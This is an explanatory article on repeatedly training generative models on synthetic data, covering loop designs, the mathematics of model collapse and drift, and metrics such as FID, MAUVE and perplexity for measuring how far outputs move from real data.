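# Repeatedly updating a model on synthetic data: how long-term stability and drift are evaluated

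## What it means to update a model repeatedly on synthetic data

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new text, images or other data that resemble them. Developers now train many of these models on a mix of real data, which come from people or the world, and synthetic data, which a model produced. They often do this repeatedly, using a model trained on synthetic data to produce more of it for training the next version. Researchers who study the long-term stability of this process want to know whether the model's outputs stay close to the real data over many repetitions and whether the model keeps its original abilities.

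### One pass through the loop

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. For any prompt, the weights determine how likely the model is to write each possible answer. These probabilities form a distribution, and a sample is one answer drawn from it.

A developer collects prompts, samples answers from the model, and puts some of those answers into a training set. The developer then updates the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller or more specialised set of data. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training examples. To see whether the update helped, the developer tests the model on held-out problems or texts, meaning ones not used in training. The updated model then answers the next batch of prompts.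 One pass of generating data, assembling a training set and updating the model is called a round, or generation.

OpenAI found such a loop in its own products. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward, a score that makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the reward happened to favour creature metaphors. The metaphors became more common in the model's samples, and some of those samples went into fine-tuning data, which made the model even more likely to produce such metaphors. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and a few with other creatures.

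The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it began. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but during training the mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. The case shows how such a loop runs but gives little evidence of its strength, because OpenAI did not report how much of the rise came from the reward and how much from reusing outputs.

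### Old data, weights and filters

Two loops that fit this description can still behave quite differently after twenty rounds, depending on what the developer does with the old data and the weights, and whether the model's output is screened or changed before it enters the training set.

For the data, the harshest rule is replace: each round trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under accumulate, the developer keeps everything and adds to it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a statistical analysis of repeated training, has a plain version of this rule, in which the fit at round *t* uses the data from all rounds 1, 2, …, *t*. A third possibility is to mix real and synthetic data in a set proportion every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture as a short formula. With *s* for the synthetic share, the fraction of a round's newly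 added data that a model generated, it reads

*D_t* = (1 − *s_t*) · *D*₀ + *s_t* · *p_t*

where *D*₀ is the distribution of the human data, *p_t* is the model's own distribution at round *t*, and *D_t* is what the next model learns from. Setting *s* to 1 gives replace, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training on real data.

The synthetic share alone does not fix what a model trains on. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 real texts and assembles 1,000 more texts each round:

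| Data rule | Training set in round 1 | Training set in round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace, *s* = 1 | 1,000 synthetic | 1,000 synthetic, all from the latest model |
| Accumulate, *s* = 1 | 1,000 real, 1,000 synthetic | 1,000 real, 9,000 synthetic |
| Mixture of fixed size, *s* = 0.5 | 500 real, 500 synthetic | 500 real, 500 synthetic |

The replace and accumulate strategies have the same synthetic share here, but after nine rounds a tenth of the accumulated pool is still real, and much of the theory depends on the real data that remains.

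The source of the real data also matters. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) draw it from a fixed collection of 1,000 short passages, so the model is never trained on new real text. They also use those passages as prompts for the synthetic data, so the real text influences that data too. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses fresh real samples in every round. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether training uses only synthetic data, keeps access to real data, or receives new real and synthetic data together. It argues that the last case has had little theoretical attention relative to its practical importance. A developer who crawls the web again for each new model is in roughly that situation.

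The choice about weights is simpler to state. Write *w*₀ for the starting weights. Under restart, round *t* computes

*w_t* = FineTune(*w*₀, *D_t*),

and under weight carry-over it computes

*w_t* = FineTune(*w*_{*t*−1}, *D_t*).

With restart, only data pass from one round to the next. Gu and colleagues run both restart and carry-over under the same data rule to isolate the effect of the inherited weights. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which concerns bias in language models, uses the same pair of designs. In its carry-over version, the experimenters discard each round's synthetic data after use, but the data's influence persists in the weights, so deleting a bad batch does not undo its effect. If *w*₀ in a restart experiment comes from a model already trained on human text, every restart brings back the influence of that text, even when *s* is 1. This does not happen when the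 experiment restarts from random weights.

A verifier, or filter, is a test, program or judge that decides which generated samples enter training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes several implications of it. SEAL fine-tunes the model on those statements, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. It does this for several candidate sets of statements, and only the set that helps most is used to train the model to write such data. The check is slow, at about 30 to 45 seconds per candidate, because each one requires fine-tuning and testing a model. Cruder filters are much faster. For example, OpenAI's remedy for the goblin problem included removing training examples that contained creature words.

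A verifier can add information that the model lacks, such as the correct answers to SEAL's questions. It can also push the loop in an unwanted direction, as the Nerdy reward did by in effect acting as a selection rule favoring outputs that mentioned goblins.

### Drift and forgetting

Drift is a change in a model's outputs or behaviour over rounds, measured against a fixed reference. For synthetic data, the most important reference is the real distribution. For example, people open job application letters in hundreds of ways, but after several rounds a model might open nearly all of its letters in five or six. Any single letter could still be good, so the loss would show only in a large collection. Severe degradation from repeated training on synthetic data is called model collapse, though papers define the term differently, and *Break Step* (2026) cites a review devoted to the definitions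 in use.

Forgetting is a decline, caused by later updates, in performance on something the model could already do. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. An update that lowers the loss on new examples may change weights that an older skill depends on, and if the new data do not exercise that skill, training will not correct the damage.

A model can drift without forgetting. OpenAI reported that the goblin habit developed gradually, without the drop in test scores that reveals some other faults. A model that once solved equations by four methods and now always uses one has also drifted, though its score on an algebra test may be unchanged.

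The reverse can also happen, even without synthetic data, when a model loses an ability while its outputs move closer to the reference. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model every month on newly written clinical notes, all of them real. The notes the model drafts may match real ones better each month while the model is losing its ability to use Portuguese. If the reference included Portuguese text, this loss would show up as drift. But a reference usually covers one sort of prompt or one collection of texts, and an evaluator who relies on it will miss the loss of abilities outside it.

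When each round restarts from *w*₀, the damage that one round does to an old skill cannot accumulate through the weights, but the model can still drift through the data.

### Why two fields measured them separately

The concept of forgetting comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn from a stream of tasks without retraining from scratch. The central problem in that field is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task rapidly destroys performance on earlier ones. According to Xie and Hu, that work has mostly concerned discriminative models, which assign labels to inputs, while research on model collapse has mostly concerned generative models that train on their own output.

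Researchers chose measurements to suit the type of model. A photograph classifier has a fixed list of labels and a correct answer for each picture, so the obvious measure is its accuracy on each old task after it learns each new one. It only assigns labels, so there is no variety of output to track. A text or image generator has no single correct output, so researchers compared collections of its outputs with the original data to assess fidelity and variety. They also tended to train generators on the same subject matter every round, so there was no earlier task for the model to forget.

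Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, put both problems into one notation. A domain *D_t* is the data available at step *t*. The memory *M_t* is whatever survives from one step to the next, whether weights, stored samples or other settings. An update process *P* then produces

*M_t* = *P*(*D_t*, *M*_{*t*−1}).

In this scheme, keeping old data and carrying weights forward are both decisions about what to put in memory. Zverev and colleagues illustrate the scheme with OpenAI's successive 2024 releases of GPT-4o, treating each release as one step that trains on new data plus part of the old.

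Both problems arise in generative replay. A developer who cannot store old data, for reasons of space or privacy, trains a generator to imitate the data and mixes its samples into later training. Continual learning researchers devised this method to protect against forgetting. But each new generator learns the old material from the previous generator's samples, which creates a synthetic data loop that can drift.

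SEAL applies a measurement from continual learning to a model that writes its own training data. Its main tests concern one update at a time, but Zweiger and colleagues also give the model a stream of passages, update it on its own statements about each, and test it again on all the earlier passages after every update.

### Where these loops run today

The most diffuse loop passes through the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and that this share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They sampled pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and corrected for the detection software's false positives and false negatives. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater,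 Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and reported 10% for July 2026. Pew's figure is likely lower because it is the raw share of pages that a single detector flagged, with no correction for those it missed. Pew's restriction to English pages cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues find that AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

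Pew also found that over a third of pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed signs of AI authorship. This figure may be more relevant to a training loop, because the synthetic share concerns newly added data, and recent pages are closer to that than the whole archive is. None of these percentages is the synthetic share of any actual model's training data, since developers select and clean what they crawl. The AI-written text on the web also comes from many companies' models rather than a single one.

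Developers also generate training data on purpose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl among the sources and states that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says the training data for the later models Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 included "synthetic data generated by other models", and reports that it removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic does not disclose the proportion of synthetic data or whether synthetic data from earlier models remains in the pool, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of training loop it uses.

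Finally, some models write their own updates. In SEAL, the model writes its own training data and can also choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, use no training data. They give a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and to its graded answers on practice problems. The model writes code that changes some of the weights, runs itself with and without the change, and then submits or withdraws the edit.

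This is a borderline case of updating on synthetic data. No generated text enters a training set, so there is no synthetic share to measure and no old data to replace or accumulate. Filtering still applies, because in the stricter version of the procedure the software tests each edit on reserved problems before the model decides whether to submit it. It also still matters which weights each session starts from. Fan and colleagues report eight such sessions in sequence, but each began from the original weights, and an accepted edit replaced the previous one. It is still unknown what happens when edits build on one another over many rounds.

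## How sampling errors build up from round to round

Under the replace rule, every model after the first learns only from a limited number of samples that the previous model produced. Any sampling error changes the new model, which then produces the next samples, and nothing in the loop moves the outputs back towards the real data.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early model collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its rarest outputs. In late model collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

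### Three sources of error

The most basic error comes from finite samples. A fair die rolled 60 times rarely shows each face exactly ten times, and if fours happen to come up too often, a model fitted to those rolls will overestimate their probability. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. It would disappear if every round used unlimited samples.

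A limited model class causes functional expressivity error. If the heights in a data set cluster around two values, a single bell curve cannot reproduce both clusters, however many measurements there are. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the first bell curve generates bell-shaped data, which the next bell curve can fit perfectly.

Functional approximation error, which comes from imperfect training, remains even with unlimited samples and a model class that contains the right answer. The training algorithm may favour some solutions over others, or minimising the loss may not be quite the same as matching the data.

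A related error can arise when a model generates data. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise in many small steps, and the process usually stops slightly before the noise is gone. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that stopping early causes collapse even if the model has learned perfectly and the sampling is otherwise exact. The distribution's fine details fade faster than its broad shape, and the outputs converge to a blend of increasingly blurred versions of the real data.

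These errors can offset or amplify one another. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution more closely, but also the noise in a particular sample.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Fitting a one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, to real data that also follow one isolates the effect of finite samples, because the model can match the real distribution and a simple formula gives the best fit exactly. The model has only two adjustable numbers, its mean *μ* and its variance *σ*², which is the average squared distance from the mean.

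In each round, the experimenter draws *n* samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the observed samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from that average. This variance is slightly too small on average, because the sample average lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. The expected shortfall is a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per fit, so after *t* fits, counting the first fit to real data,

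E[*σ_t*²] = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* · *σ*².

The mean wanders at the same time. Each fit misses the previous mean by a random amount whose expected square is the current variance divided by *n*. These misses are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up:

E[(*μ_t* − *μ*)²] = (*σ*²/*n*) · [1 + (1 − 1/*n*) + … + (1 − 1/*n*)^(*t*−1)] = [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*] · *σ*².

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 fits is about 0.37 times the original, and the expected squared error of the mean is about 0.63 times the original variance. With 1,000 samples per round, the figures are about 0.90 and 0.10. The two always add up to the original variance. If many experimenters ran the loop separately and pooled their final outputs, the pool would on average be as spread out as the real data, but each experimenter's curve would typically be too narrow and centred in the wrong place. The calculation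 assumes that every round draws its samples independently, which can be false if rounds reuse a random seed.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when computing the variance corrects the shortfall. The estimate becomes unbiased, and the average variance over many runs stays at *σ*². A typical run still shrinks, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the product of many such factors is usually below 1 even though each factor averages 1. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 0.75 of the starting value. With *n* = 100, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 0.36*σ*², while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at *σ*². The correction also makes the mean drift further. Its expected squared error after *t* rounds is *tσ*²/*n*, which grows without limit.

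*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. With the unbiased estimate, the expected square root of the covariance, which in one dimension is the standard deviation, shrinks at least geometrically, by a factor that approaches 1 as *n* grows. In the one-dimensional example with 100 samples, the expected standard deviation falls to about 0.78 of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the variance goes to zero in almost every run while the expected distance from the real distribution grows to infinity. Their theorems assume the replace rule, which the published article misstated until Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed the formula in an *Author Correction*.

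Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated how typical runs differ from the average. They treated the mean as known, estimated only the variance from 100 samples per round, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. After 100 rounds, the variance had fallen from its starting value of 1 to below 0.05 in about 10% of runs. After 500 rounds, it was below 0.05 in more than 70% of runs, while the largest variance exceeded 10,000. They argue that the typical run matters more than the average because a developer of a large language model sees the outcome of only one training process.

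### Losing a rare word

The variance of a bell curve can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. In text, a loss can be complete after a single round. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a token has probability 1/1,000 and that each round trains on 1,000 tokens. The chance that the sample contains no copy of it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If a token is missing from one round's training set, a model that estimates probabilities only by counting tokens gives it a probability of zero and can never generate it. Under the replace rule, each new training set contains only the latest model's output, so no later training set will contain the token.

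This process doesn't favour common tokens over rare ones. The sample contains exactly one copy of the rare token about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time, so its expected frequency stays at 1/1,000. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) points out that this is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which a gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance alone. A token's frequency can recover after falling, unless it has reached zero.

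If the loop continues, the model will lose every token but one. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this total collapse. They study a model that predicts the next token by counting what followed a given context, meaning the tokens just before it. Let *H_t* be the probability that two tokens drawn from the model after *t* fits are different. In terms of this quantity, their result is

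E[*H_t*] = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* · *H*₀.

The factor is the same as for the Gaussian variance. Drawing twice from a model that estimates probabilities by counting is equivalent to picking two examples from its training set at random, with replacement, and the probability that both picks are the same example is 1/*n*. Variance behaves the same way because it is half the expected squared difference between two draws.

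Seddik and colleagues also show that the probability of the process ending on a given token equals that token's original frequency. A token that made up 5% of the real data has a 5% chance of being the only one left. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves total collapse for a much broader class of distributions. As in the token case, the average over all possible runs stays equal to the original distribution.

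Seddik and colleagues put the expected time to total collapse between roughly *n* and *n*² rounds, where *n* is the number of samples per round for one context. If *n* is 1,000 and two tokens drawn from the original distribution differ 90% of the time, the bounds are about 900 and 900,000 rounds. Their simulations suggest the actual time grows roughly in proportion to *n*. Even in a huge corpus, *n* may be small for a given context. In their simulations, training on samples from several recent models instead of only the latest delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

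A neural network does not estimate probabilities from counts alone, so it does not necessarily lose a token permanently when a sample omits it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared several small networks with the Wright–Fisher model. Networks that generated sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than Wright–Fisher predicts, but spurious items also persisted. An image generator lost variety faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs. Without real data, it went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

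Text generators can also lose phrases while keeping the individual words. Riis repeatedly retrained a simple model on its own output, starting from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The model predicted each word from the two before it, or from fewer words when it had no record of that pair. As rare word combinations disappeared, it relied more often on the shorter context, and its prose became more generic.

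A category can likewise survive while its most typical members become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round, they added fresh real images and deliberately perturbed some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The perturbation pushed other images into the category and moved typical bags away from its centre. The result therefore does not show how quickly finite sampling alone would have eroded the category.

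### The original language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards at about 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured its perplexity on held-out real text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 34 is roughly like choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real data lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34.

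To make each synthetic data set, the researchers divided the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing as much synthetic text as there was real text. The next model trained on these continuations, and the process ran for nine rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. They used real validation text to choose which model to build on, and they note that collapse could be worse in practice without that selection.

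Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they made five passes over the data per round and kept none of the original text. That would take the score from 34 to somewhere between the mid-50s and the low 60s, which is much worse than training on real text but far better than the model's score before any fine-tuning. In another version, they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round and made ten passes. The degradation was minor, with plotted perplexities roughly between 32 and 42. Because the number of passes also changed, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the real data.

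The first model, trained on real text, also scored the text that later models produced. Later models wrote more passages that it scored as highly probable, which fits the theory of disappearing tails, but also some that it scored as extremely improbable. In one example, a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth-round model to list jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might explain the decline, so they reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. The resulting models performed even worse, with perplexity about double the original.

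The experiment showed that a pre-trained language model could deteriorate in such a loop, but it did not separate the three sources of error. The model generated text by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of sampling at random. This method discards unlikely wording, so some of the narrowing could have occurred even with unlimited data.

### How quickly collapse happens

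Proofs that collapse eventually happens don't establish how many rounds it takes. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast it happens in simple models under the replace rule. In a model that estimates word probabilities from counts, a word's survival depends mainly on how often it appeared in the original corpus. The table applies their formula, which gives a lower bound that is nearly exact for rare words.

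| Occurrences in the original corpus | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A word that occurs ten times as often as another lasts about ten times as many rounds. Suresh and colleagues compared their bounds with results from models trained repeatedly on WikiText-2, with a million tokens generated per round. The bounds closely matched the number of distinct tokens that survived, even though the proof does not cover some of the models tested, which used the preceding words as context.

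For the Gaussian, they show that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding a level *ε* after *k* rounds is at most

(*σ*₀/*ε*) · exp(−*k*/(4*n* − 1)),

where *σ*₀ is the starting standard deviation. With 100 samples per round, this guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value after about 2,100 rounds. With ten times as many samples, the guarantee takes about ten times as many rounds. Suresh and colleagues infer that collapse could be very slow in practice, because real training sets are so large.

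That reassurance applies best to common material. A corpus of a trillion tokens may contain only three descriptions of a particular village festival, and whether they survive depends on how many there are, not on the size of the corpus. The inference also holds only if models fit their data almost as well as possible.

In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) estimate when the first item disappears. They approximate the chance that an item with initial probability *p* survives *t* rounds of *n* samples each as 1 − exp(−2*np*/*t*), then multiply these chances across all items to get the chance that none has been lost. In simulations with 100 items and a million samples per round, the first loss came after 45.6 rounds on average, close to the predicted 46.4. It came this early despite the large samples because the timing depends largely on the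 rarest items.

The same formula predicted the loss of states in a small neural network. The network learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then trained repeatedly on 100,000 of its own samples per round. Across 100 runs, the first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of times closely matched the theory. Finite sampling was enough to explain the losses in this case. Gilestro's networks departed from the same kind of theory in both directions, so the match may not carry over to other architectures or to data with many more rare items.

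### How much data would prevent it

If finite samples cause the damage, larger samples should limit it. Xu and colleagues work out how fast the samples must grow by treating the loop as a random walk, in which each round moves the model's estimate by one random step. Consider a bell curve whose variance is known to be 1, so that only the mean needs estimating. A fit to *n_t* samples adds 1/*n_t* to the expected squared error. After *T* fits, the total is

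1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁ + … + 1/*n*_{*T*−1}.

With a constant sample size *n*, this sum equals *T*/*n* and grows without limit. If the sample size doubles every round, the sum never exceeds 2/*n*₀. Much slower growth is enough to keep it bounded, as long as the sample size grows slightly faster than in proportion to the round number. If it grows in exact proportion (100, 200, 300 and so on), the error still grows without limit, but very slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the same threshold for a Gaussian's variance, which shrinks to zero unless sample sizes grow faster than linearly.

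Xu and colleagues tested three simple distributions over 2,000 rounds, starting with 100 samples and increasing the sample size in proportion to *t*^1.1, where *t* is the round number. The error levelled off, whereas it kept growing when the sample size was constant. But the final round required about 428,000 samples.

Even without such growth, a round can bring the estimate closer to the truth by luck. For the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, with the same number of samples in every round, the first model trained on synthetic data has about a 35% chance of being more accurate than the model trained on real data, whatever the sample size. Xu and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian case this chance stays below one half, no matter how many rounds follow or how much synthetic data each uses.

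All of this assumes that the errors are unbiased. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but a bias pushes the estimate the same way every time. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a mean that have the same expected squared error in a single round. One is unbiased and uses 100 samples. The other uses 200 samples but adds a constant of 1/√200, about 0.07. After 100 rounds, the typical error of the unbiased method is about 1 in each dimension, while the biased method has moved the estimate by about 7.

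The sample size must therefore grow faster in a biased loop. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in this example, the sample size must grow faster than the square of the round number. If the bias does not depend on the sample size, no amount of growth prevents collapse. Beam search and the early stop in diffusion models may be examples of this, since both alter a model's output in ways that generating more samples does not correct.

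## Measuring how far a model's outputs have moved

Any drift in a bell curve can be described by changes in its centre and width. The outputs of a language or image model can change in far more ways, and researchers disagree about which changes count as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use. Many of the papers never stated their definition, and some switched definitions partway through.

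### What counts as collapse

Three of the definitions concern a model's average error on real data. Some researchers count any increase over the error of a model trained only on real data as collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase, often without saying how large, and others require an error that grows without limit as the rounds continue.

The shape of the output distribution can also change in four ways. Its variance may shrink towards zero, or its tails may disappear. Its modes, the separate clusters in the data, may vanish or merge, as when a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs starts to draw animals that mix the two. The model may also produce outputs that could not have come from the real distribution.

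Error normally falls at a predictable rate as the training set grows. Under the eighth definition, a model has collapsed if synthetic data change this scaling relationship, for instance by making extra data less helpful. Researchers can detect such a change only by training several models on data sets of different sizes. Unlimited growth in error is even harder to observe, because every experiment ends after a finite number of rounds.

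The repeatedly refitted bell curve can meet one definition and fail another. Schaeffer and colleagues measure its error with the Wasserstein distance, the cost of the cheapest way to move the probability in one distribution until it matches another. If moving a unit of probability costs the square of the distance it travels, the result for two one-dimensional bell curves is

*W*² = (*μ_t* − *μ*)² + (*σ_t* − *σ*)².

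The first term is the shift in the centre and the second is the change in width. When each fit uses the corrected variance, which divides by *n* − 1, the expected first term grows without limit as the centre wanders, while the expected second term never exceeds 2*σ*². With 100 samples per round, the two terms average about 1.0*σ*² and 0.45*σ*² after 100 rounds, and about 10*σ*² and 1.8*σ*² after 1,000. The width also shrinks towards zero, but the distance grows mainly because the centre moves, rather than because the tails vanish.

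If each fit divides by *n* instead, the width still vanishes, but the expected squared distance always stays below 2*σ*². This version counts as collapse if the term means vanishing variance, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues trace a published dispute to the same ambiguity. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a face-image generator while adding synthetic images to the pool. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) cited the same plot as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

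### Distances to real data

The Wasserstein distance can compare any two collections, as long as we can measure the distance between individual items. For images and text, researchers usually use a fixed neural network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and the number of samples needed to estimate the Wasserstein distance accurately rises steeply with the dimension.

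The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the error measure in the dispute over face images, is much easier to compute. It uses embeddings from Inception, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and keeps only their average and covariance, which describes how the coordinates vary together. It then applies the many-dimensional version of the bell-curve formula. A score of zero means the averages and covariances match.

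The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares only the means and covariances of image embeddings, so it can miss other differences between distributions. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is +1 for half of the real images and −1 for the other half. A generator whose images have normally distributed values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, matches that coordinate's mean and variance exactly. The generator has merged two modes into one, but the coordinate adds nothing to the FID. Small samples also inflate the score, so a fair comparison needs the same number of images in every round.

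The optimal-transport dataset distance extends the idea to labelled data. Here the cost of matching one labelled item to another has two parts:

cost = (distance between the items)² + (Wasserstein distance between the two label groups)².

A label group is the set of all items in one data set that share a label. If a model starts labelling half of its boots as sandals, a comparison of the images alone shows no change, but the sandal group now contains boots and the distance rises. If the model swaps the two labels consistently, the distance stays at zero, because each group still has an exact counterpart under the other name. The method also needs labels, which ordinary text rarely has.

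MAUVE is a common measure for text. It groups the embeddings of real and generated texts into clusters and compares how each collection is distributed across them, with a score near 1 indicating a close match. If a model stops writing about a subject, the corresponding cluster no longer contains generated texts. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that refine a whole passage in steps, reports that MAUVE detected collapse across samples in controlled tests. In one form of such collapse, a model repeatedly produces the same article with different names and numbers.

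### Two kinds of perplexity

Perplexity can measure how well the model predicts real text or how well another model predicts the text that the first model generates. These two scores can move in opposite directions.

For the first kind, the model from round *t* scores held-out real texts. If each text has *L* tokens, then

log(perplexity on real text) = [H(*D*₀) + KL(*D*₀ ‖ *p_t*)] / *L*.

H(*D*₀) is the entropy of the real distribution, the unpredictability that remains even with a perfect model. The KL divergence is the added loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Since H(*D*₀) is the same in every round, a sustained rise in this perplexity means that the model has moved away from the reference distribution.

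To calculate perplexity, the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Perplexity also reflects the average loss across all tokens, which hides changes in rare material. If a token makes up one in a thousand tokens of real text and the model halves that token's probability everywhere, perplexity rises by less than 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish this average from tail risk, the average loss on rare real examples alone.

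The choice of reference text also affects the result. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) classed a model as degraded once its perplexity on a held-out novel had doubled. Of 15 runs with one small model, 11 met this criterion when the novel was *Sense and Sensibility*, and all 15 did when it was *Moby Dick*.

For the second kind, often called generative perplexity, a fixed judge model *q* scores the generated text:

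log(perplexity of generated text) = [H(*p_t*) + KL(*p_t* ‖ *q*)] / *L*.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that the first term is now the entropy of the model under test, so a model can improve its score by losing variety. Suppose the judge gives one text a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. A generator that matches these probabilities scores 1.5 bits per text on average, while one that always writes the first text gets a better (lower) score of 1 bit.

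Researchers often report word entropy alongside generative perplexity to catch repetition. They count how often each token occurs in a text, turn the counts into probabilities *p_i*, and compute −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*. This entropy is high when a text uses many tokens about equally often. Franca and Tong built an untrained generator that passes both checks. It repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and produces the same sequence every time.

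| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion weights | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Repeating list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The list beats the trained model on both of the usual scores, and only the comparison with real text reveals the problem. Franca and Tong were evaluating diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps and for which perplexity on real text is usually impossible to compute exactly. Their argument applies equally to repeated training, where narrowing is one of the main problems evaluators want to detect.

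One problem is that perplexity and entropy are both computed on one text at a time and then averaged. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that repeating the best-scoring output never worsens the average under such a scheme. A generator can reach the best achievable combination of perplexity and entropy by alternating between two fluent, varied documents.

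Averages can also hide two opposite faults. *Open CDLM* combined 205 repetitive texts (average entropy 5.118) with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages (average entropy 5.650). The mixture's entropy was within about 0.1% of the reference value, and its generative perplexity was 25% lower, which looks like an improvement.

### Diversity of wording

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The unique *n*-gram score, also called distinct-*n*, divides the number of different *n*-grams in a collection by the total number. Self-BLEU compares each output with others from the same model and measures how many short phrases they share, so a high value means the outputs resemble one another. Both scores are popular and easy to compute because they need neither real data nor access to the model's probabilities.

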